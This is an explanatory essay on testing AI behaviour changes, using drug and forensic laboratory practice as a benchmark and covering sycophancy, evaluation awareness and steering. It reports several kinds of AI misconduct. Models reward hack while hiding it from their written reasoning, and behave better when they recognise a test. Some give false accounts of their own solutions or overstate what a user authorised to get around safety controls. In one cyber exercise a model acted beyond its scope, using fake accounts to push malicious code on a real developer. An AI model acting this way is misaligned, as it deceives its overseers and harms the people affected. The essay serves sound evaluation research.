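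The FBI objected to calling these results false negatives. It said they came from chance differences between samples taken from the flask, because a small sample may contain too few of the mutant bacteria to detect. GAO replied that it was assessing the whole process, from sampling to analysis. Even if the FBI was right about the cause, investigators relying on the process would still have missed the mutation. GAO took no position on the FBI's conclusions about who sent the letters.

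The same distinction applies to a steering vector. If harmful compliance rises only when users reach the model through the full service, good results on short requests sent directly to the model provide little reassurance.

### Testing into compliance

Drug regulators call it "testing into compliance" when a batch of tablets fails its assay, the analyst repeats the test and gets a pass, and the company releases the batch without explaining the first result.

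Suppose each tablet must contain at least 90 mg of the drug but contains 89 mg, and the measurements have a standard deviation of 1 mg. A single test has a 16% chance of giving 90 mg or more. If the company can test up to ten times and stop at the first pass, its chance of releasing the batch rises to 82%.

In *United States v. Barr Laboratories* (1993), a case about a generic drug maker, a federal court in New Jersey ruled that a company must investigate a failing result and can't simply retest a batch until it passes and then release it. However, the court did not accept that a company must reject a batch after every failing result, because the analyst may have made a mistake.

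The FDA later set out a procedure in its guidance on out-of-specification results, which it finalized in 2006 and revised in 2022:

1. The laboratory looks for an error, such as a wrong dilution, and keeps the original test solutions so that it can examine them.
2. If it finds a clear error, it invalidates the result and repeats the test.
3. If it doesn't, the company widens the investigation to include manufacturing. It may also retest the original sample, preferably with a different analyst. A written procedure must already specify the maximum number of retests.
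4. The company keeps the failing result on record and considers it when deciding whether to release the batch.

The guidance also warns against using averages to hide a failure. Results of 89, 89 and 92 mg average 90 mg, which would just pass even though two of the three tests failed.

For a behavior intervention, the obvious counterpart to retesting a sample until it passes is trying different training seeds or steering strengths until one passes. The comparison is imperfect because a new seed produces a different model and a different strength changes the model's behavior, so each attempt is more like making another batch than retesting the same one. Trying several versions is a normal part of development, and one of them may really be better.

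A developer who uses the same result to choose a version and to validate it can validate a model that would usually fail the test. Suppose the acceptance criterion is that a model complies with at most 4% of 500 harmful requests. A developer trains ten models with different seeds, each with a true compliance rate of 5%. If the developer tests each model on a new set of 500 requests, each has about an 18% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is about 86%. If the developer must then test the chosen model on another 500 requests, its chance of passing that test is about 18%.

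Raj's steering experiments came close to this situation, since only 9 of the 24 settings that met his strictest limit passed again on new data. A developer should therefore fix the number of final tests in advance, as well as list the versions it rejected. The FDA's change control plans for AI medical devices similarly restrict repeat tests of a failed change.

Some retests are legitimate. If a developer finds that a token limit cut off the model's replies before the judge model read them, it should invalidate the test, correct the limit and start again. But people are more likely to look for such errors after a failure than a pass. A token limit that cut off the harmful part of a reply could produce a false pass, and nobody would investigate it if the procedure covered only failures. The developer should check for the same errors whatever the result.

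### Samples that analysts know are tests

Accredited laboratories regularly take proficiency tests, in which an organizer sends them samples whose contents it knows. In an open test, analysts know they are being tested but not what the samples contain. In a blind test, the organizer disguises the samples as routine work. Some reports call open tests single-blind and blind tests double-blind.

Analysts may treat an open test differently without intending to cheat. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* describes laboratories that measure a test sample several times and report the average, although they measure routine samples only once. Averaging four measurements halves the random error. The paper also mentions anecdotal reports of laboratories stopping other work and recalibrating their instruments before a test.

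For *Crisis in Drug Testing* (JAMA, 1985), Hansen, Caudill and Boone of the CDC sent disguised urine samples to 13 laboratories that served methadone clinics. The table shows the range of error rates from the best laboratory to the worst.

| Drug | Missed when present | Reported when absent |
|---|---|---|
| Barbiturates | 11–94% | 0–6% |
| Amphetamines | 19–100% | 0–37% |
| Methadone | 0–33% | 0–66% |
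| Cocaine | 0–100% | 0–6% |
| Codeine | 0–100% | 0–7% |
| Morphine | 5–100% | 0–10% |

The researchers concluded that laboratories took more care with samples they knew were tests. But they also found that laboratories often couldn't detect drugs at the concentrations their contracts required, and extra care might not have fixed that. So high error rates on disguised samples don't by themselves show that the same laboratories would have done better on samples they knew were tests.

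### How much worse blind results are

Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001) provide the clearest comparison of open and disguised testing in *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing*. They sent portions of the same blood to up to 42 certified laboratories, both openly as test samples and disguised as patients' samples. The laboratories reported unacceptable results for 4.5% of the open samples and 17.7% of the disguised ones.

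In the first phase, 13 of the 22 laboratories performed significantly differently on the open and blind samples. Seven passed the open test but would have failed the blind one, and two of these had gross discrepancies. However, Parsons and colleagues considered most differences too small to matter clinically. Because both tests used the same blood, their study is strong evidence that open tests can overstate accuracy, though the blind samples also went through extra handling.

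A smaller study, EPA's *National Lead Laboratory Accreditation Program* (2001), found a similar pattern in 12 laboratories that measured lead in dust and paint. All their results were acceptable in an open test. When the laboratories' clients later submitted samples from the same batches, mixed in with their ordinary samples, about 11% of the results fell outside the same limits.

If the true failure rate in the open test had also been 11%, there would have been only about a 2% chance of all 31 results being acceptable. That calculation treats the results as independent, but only three or four laboratories produced all the unacceptable results for each type of sample. A few weak laboratories could have been lucky in the open test, where each one analyzed only one sample of each type. The evidence for a difference is therefore weaker than it would be if the results were independent.

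Other comparisons are harder to interpret. Davis, Hawks and Blanke (1988), in *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing*, sent open and blind samples to 50 laboratories. The laboratories appeared to miss more drugs in the blind samples, but the researchers had serious difficulty running the blind tests and comparing the results. Boone, Hansen and colleagues (1982), in *Laboratory evaluation and assistance efforts*, concluded from CDC surveys that good results on mailed test samples did not necessarily mean good results for patients.

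Reilly (1999), in *Evaluation of mycology laboratory proficiency testing*, compared how well laboratories identified fungi in open tests and in patients' specimens. Error rates were similar for the common yeast *Candida albicans*, but for several other fungi they were higher in patients' specimens. The open tests used ideal specimens grown in the best conditions, so part of the difference may have come from easier samples rather than extra effort.

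These studies make it likely that laboratories often do worse on blind tests, but they don't establish a typical difference. Most of them are more than 20 years old, and laboratories have since become more automated. For AI evaluations, the fungus study is a warning that a test can be too easy even when nobody gives it special treatment.

### Disguised cases in Houston

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which mainly serves the city's police, has run a blind testing program since 2015. Its quality staff, who are separate from the analysts, create false cases and submit them through the police evidence system. They aim for these cases to make up about 5% of each section's caseload.

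Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, describe the work needed to run such a program. Staff invent suspects' names and addresses, and police officers let the staff put the officers' names on requests. For alcohol tests, the staff buy blood with a known alcohol content and remove the supplier's label. The first 400 tubes cost about $16,000, while false cases in most other sections cost little. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a program needs at least two full-time employees.

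Analysts still recognized some of the false cases. The handwriting on several forms was too neat for a police officer's, so the quality staff started writing with their nondominant hands. In another case, the fingerprints on a crowbar were where nobody using it normally would hold it. Analysts receive a gift card for spotting a false case and pay $1 for wrongly suspecting a real one. They have to explain their reasons so that the staff can make future false cases harder to recognize.

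By the end of 2018, the laboratory had completed 901 cases and rated all of them satisfactory. Analysts had recognized 51 as tests. In another 40, firearms examiners knew they were checking a colleague's conclusion, which leaves 810 that were apparently fully disguised.

This is a good record, but it depends on what the laboratory counts as satisfactory. In one case, an analyst extracted only parts of some text messages from a phone. In another, two people overlooked a request to examine an item for fingerprints, and the analysis made that examination impossible. The laboratory changed its procedures after both cases, but neither counted against the perfect score. The paper also doesn't compare the results with open tests of the same difficulty, so it can't show whether the analysts did worse when they didn't know they were being tested.

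*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) raises a similar question. It reports 51 cases in which examiners compared bullets or cartridge cases to see whether the same gun had fired them. The examiners made no false matches or false exclusions, but they answered "inconclusive" for 119 of the 386 pairs that matched (31%) and 106 of the 143 that didn't (74%).

Together, that is 43% of the pairs with a known answer. The paper gives 40.3% because its total includes 29 items unsuitable for comparison. The laboratory accepts an inconclusive answer if it is technically sound, and staff deliberately made some samples difficult. Even so, an error rate of zero means much less when examiners decline to answer so often. If a judge model can label a reply "unclear", the acceptance criteria should limit how often it does so.

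Developers can check their scoring by mixing replies that experts have already labeled in with the ordinary replies, in the same format, and having the same people or judge model score them all. Human raters should also not know which replies come from the changed model, because they may expect it to do better.

Being checked doesn't make a judge model more accurate, but the developer may still treat the labeled replies differently. Suppose the judge is wrong 10% of the time, and the developer runs it three times on each labeled reply and takes the majority verdict. If the judge's errors are independent, the majority verdict will be wrong on 2.8% of the labeled replies. If the developer then runs the judge once on each ordinary reply to save money, the error rate there will be 10%, more than three times the reported rate. A separate problem is that some models can recognize when they are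 being evaluated.

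## Behavior changes in released and near-release models

Few developers have published enough about a behavior change for outsiders to judge how they tested it. OpenAI did so after withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. The update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and reinforced their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

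### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finetunes its models partly by rating their replies with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its later account, it added that the changes together had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

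Each change had looked beneficial on its own, so the resulting behavior may have come from an interaction between them, which testing them one at a time can't reveal. But OpenAI also tested the combined model before releasing it.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test sets | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus subjects such as suicide and health | Did not block the release |
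| Expert testers | How the model felt in use | Some thought its behavior slightly off |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The expert testers didn't identify the problem as sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' vague unease against good scores and satisfied users. It released the update and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

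The A/B test was also weak because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model to earn that kind of approval. The ratings could therefore rise even if the replies had not become more useful.

OpenAI completed the release on a Friday and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Monitoring caught the problem quickly, but only after the update had reached ChatGPT's users, some of whom rely on it for personal advice.

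OpenAI then changed its release rules so that hallucination, deception, reliability and personality problems can block a release, as safety problems already could. It committed to acting on indirect measurements or testers' judgment even when an A/B test looks good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

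These changes add the missing test and give testers more influence. But OpenAI didn't say what sycophancy score would block a release or how strongly testers would have to object. If testers are again uneasy about a model that scores well, the decision to release it will still depend on someone's judgment.

### Google's penalty on written reasoning

A developer can also measure the right behavior through a signal that training has made unreliable. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to this written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task properly, for example by writing a program that recognizes its test cases and prints the expected answers.

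Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) explains that the run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

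Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start of training and left 112 unmentioned. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the suspicious features, it took 1,260 at the end and left about 459 unmentioned. Someone who monitored only the wording of the reasoning would have reported a 61% improvement, even though the model took more shortcuts and left about four times as many unmentioned.

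A penalty on the reasoning can produce this result because the model can avoid the penalty either by not taking the shortcut or by taking it without writing about it. If the shortcut still earns a high score, training favors the second.

Google ran a comparable control in which the scoring no longer had access to the model's reasoning, and hacking terms stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in wording, though a comparison of two runs can't show how much the result varies with the training seed. The 26% rise is also an uncertain measure of hacking, since some honest solutions may share the same features.

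Google could recognize the problem because it examined the solutions as well as the reasoning, which is the purpose of an orthogonal method. Dragan and Popa cite the case as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Similarly, if a finetune against over-refusal penalized apologies, the model might stop apologizing but keep refusing harmless requests.

The damage would extend beyond the evaluation, because developers commonly have one language model read another's reasoning and actions to catch misbehavior in use. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports from tests at the UK's AI Security Institute that many of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

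### Models that recognize tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that someone is testing it. The model may mention the test in its answer or reasoning, or researchers may find signs of this awareness only in the activations. Evaluation awareness undermines a test only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic permits its Claude models to notice tests but wants them to behave the same way regardless. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the blogger cheema calls this consistency "evaluation invariance".

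Evaluation awareness is now very common. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

Anthropic's own figure, 43%, is narrower because it counts only conversations in which awareness of the test seemed to influence a concrete choice. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look inside the model during simulated conversations, and a judge model scored the evidence. Three earlier Claude models scored between 32% and 36% on the same measure.

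When awareness is present in 96% of cases, its effect is hard to measure by comparing cases with and without it. In a test with 200 cases, only about eight would lack awareness, and those eight may differ from the rest in other ways.

Help Net Security, a news site, reported in November 2026 that Anthropic thinks the model's frequent suspicion that it is being tested makes its real-world behavior harder to predict. Anthropic still rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior as low. According to cheema, Anthropic's published results offer little or no estimate of how much this awareness improves or worsens the model's behavior. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how much to discount the other results.

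One way to estimate the effect is to tell the model that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with Claude Fable 5.2, which is Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, and with its predecessor, on a task that offered an obvious opportunity to cheat. In one of the two conditions, the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The table shows how often each model cheated.

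| Model | No mention of a benchmark | Benchmark mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model cheated 23 percentage points less often than the older one without the extra line, and 46 points less often with it. A developer whose test was easy to recognize could therefore report twice the improvement that a less obvious test would show. Even the 23-point figure may be too high, because the newer model may sometimes have recognized the test without being told.

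These results are tentative. They come from a few days' work on one task, and peralice chose the added line because it had looked the most revealing in earlier tests. In the same experiment, peralice read some of the attempts that an automated grader had marked as cheating and at first thought the grader was wrong. The grader was right, and the model had given a false account of its own solution. People who check a judge model's verdicts need to examine what the tested model did, because its explanation may mislead them.

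### An unresolved disagreement about a real incident

Developers and outside testers can disagree about whether a newer model has improved or has only recognized the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns an exercise in which UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. UK AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and in 9 of 43 runs the model acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

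Newer models behaved better in later tests. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about the reason, which could be better training or greater awareness of being evaluated. The reason matters to users because improvements that depend on recognizing a test may disappear in ordinary use. To settle the question, testers would have to vary how recognizable the exercise was and see whether the improvement remained. More runs of the same exercise wouldn't be enough.

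Developers sometimes decide that a test is no longer usable. Anthropic withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios designed to provoke blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. It explained, in a passage quoted by Willison, that the model often said it was being tested and that the tests were many similar variations on only three scenarios. A laboratory would likewise discard results after a failed system suitability test. But publishing the full results with a warning would have been more informative, because outsiders could have compared them with later tests.

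Regulated laboratories disguise some proficiency tests as routine work, and AI developers are starting to do something similar. In the system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, the developer's published report on the model's capabilities and safety tests, OpenAI uses a test set that represents difficult conversations from real use. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use and has auditing agents search for misbehavior, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). The article also warns that unrealistic data or tool responses can reveal a test.

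### Steering against test awareness

Researchers can also try to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic did this before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become more aware of tests during the later stages of its training. Anthropic built some steering vectors from pairs of contrasting statements, such as one that a scenario was fictional and one that it was real. It took others from a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into simpler components that researchers can often interpret.

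Steering with these vectors made the model mention tests less often, and it sometimes gave more misaligned responses. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes a similar experiment on a later model, in which Anthropic suppressed internal signs of awareness that the model hadn't put into words.

A model may behave worse after steering for at least two reasons. It may have been behaving well because it recognized the test, or the steering may have disrupted its behavior in general. Researchers can distinguish the two with the usual control, which is to steer with a random or unrelated vector.

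Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tests without steering and in 8% after steering to reduce its test awareness. If steering with random vectors raises the rate to only 2%, reduced awareness probably explains most of the increase. If random vectors raise it to 7%, the experiment shows very little about awareness.

UK AISI repeated this kind of experiment on GLM-5, a model with publicly available weights. According to gentic.news, the results undermine the standard practice of treating random or unrelated vectors as neutral controls. One unrelated vector was about where to place things on shelves. If such a vector also changes how the model behaves in a safety test, a comparison with unsteered behavior can't isolate the effect of awareness. The random controls in Luo and colleagues' sycophancy study were not neutral either.

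Unrelated vectors are still worth testing if researchers use enough of them and don't assume they have no effect. A large set of matched controls, like the one Luo and colleagues used, would also make experiments on test awareness much stronger.

A positive control is also possible. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* trained a model to add type hints, a kind of optional label, to its Python code during evaluations but not in ordinary use. The researchers therefore knew how the model behaved when it did not think it was being tested. A steering vector made it behave the same way during an evaluation, so the method can work when a model does recognize that it is being tested. But adding type hints is much simpler than deciding whether to deceive someone, and a vector that works for one may fail for the other.

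*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) steered several open models towards and away from test awareness. This significantly changed their safety behavior, but the changes differed between models, so a developer can't apply one model's correction for test awareness to another.

### Which parts of a protocol appear in system cards

System cards report far more testing than most published studies of interventions, but they describe whole models, so they are poor records of any single behavior change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 compares the model with earlier ones on many behaviors. However, it describes training only in general terms and doesn't list which changes Anthropic made to alter which behavior, so readers can't attribute a difference in scores between models to a particular finetune.

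*Criteria set in advance.* Anthropic has defined thresholds for the most dangerous capabilities. For biological and chemical weapons, the lower threshold is meaningfully helping someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and the higher one is replacing the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Someone still has to decide which test results meet these descriptions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold but wanted to know what result would have counted as reaching it.

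The Mythos 5.1 card's summary compares the model's refusals with those of its predecessors but doesn't state how large a decline would be acceptable. The model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. A limit on damage is supposed to control this trade-off. Anthropic may have had good reasons to accept the decline, but readers can't tell whether it set the limit before or after seeing the results.

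The cards cover protected behaviors better. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reports responses to harmful requests alongside refusals of harmless ones. Its card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that sycophancy improved markedly but that excessively discouraging or moralizing "wet blanket" responses became slightly more common. Measuring both sycophancy and excessive negativity is good practice, since a developer who reduces flattery may make a model needlessly negative. Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5 voiced awareness of being tested much more often.

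*Repeat runs.* The Mythos 5.1 card gives error bars for some scores, and Anthropic tested the final version of the model unless it specified otherwise. This is enough to support a claim about this release, but not a claim that the same training recipe would work on the next model.

A developer should set rules for retesting, including what would make a test invalid, before seeing the score. One result in the Mythos 5.1 card shows why. Anthropic tested whether a version of the model without safeguards could run online influence campaigns, and the model's score fell within the range associated with one of the company's risk thresholds. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people. Both objections are reasonable, but the simulated people would have been just as unrealistic if the model had scored below the threshold.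 A drug company, by comparison, needs evidence of a specific error before it can invalidate a failed test.

After testing revealed problems in Claude Mythos 5, including in some areas of child safety, Anthropic largely dealt with them by changing the system prompt on its own website and left changes to the training for future models. The Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 cards also report that safety instructions in the system prompt improved responses to harmful requests. Customers who build products on these models may use different instructions, so a result obtained with Anthropic's prompt doesn't cover those products.

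The baseline can change as well. In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, OpenAI compares the new model with the latest versions of its older ones, so the older models' scores may differ slightly from those published when they launched. This comparison fairly describes what current users would notice. Readers would also need results for a fixed original version, which the FDA expects under its change control plans.

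### What may exist internally

Smaller updates often have less documentation than major releases. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it admitted that its release notes for the April 2025 update had not explained the changes well enough. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the same month without a safety report, according to Kahn and Nolan's *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*.

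In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI is candid about its decisions but gives almost no data. It omits the test scores, the number of people in the A/B test, the number of testers who had doubts, and the versions it tried and rejected. OpenAI must have some of this information, and its use of tests that can block a release implies that it has internal pass marks. The absence of such details from public documents is therefore weak evidence that a developer skipped a step. But outsiders can't count a criterion as set in advance if nobody outside the company saw it in advance.

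METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, has seen some of the information Anthropic withholds. In October 2026 it published a review of the part of Anthropic's risk report on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. It had raised its rating from "very low" after reports of how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

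METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR's agreement therefore does not validate that training, and its main reason for agreeing will weaken as models become more capable.

METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. In chemistry terms, these methods have no established detection limit. One way to estimate this limit would be to give the auditors several models deliberately trained to misbehave, including some that do so rarely, as in the experiments on emergent misalignment, and count how many they catch.

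The withheld material made METR less confident in one respect, because some examples led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic later reported in the Mythos 5.1 card that it caught the model working around safety controls, sometimes by overstating what a user had authorized, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. That figure comes from the same kind of monitoring and counts only the cases it caught, so it should be read with METR's concern in mind.
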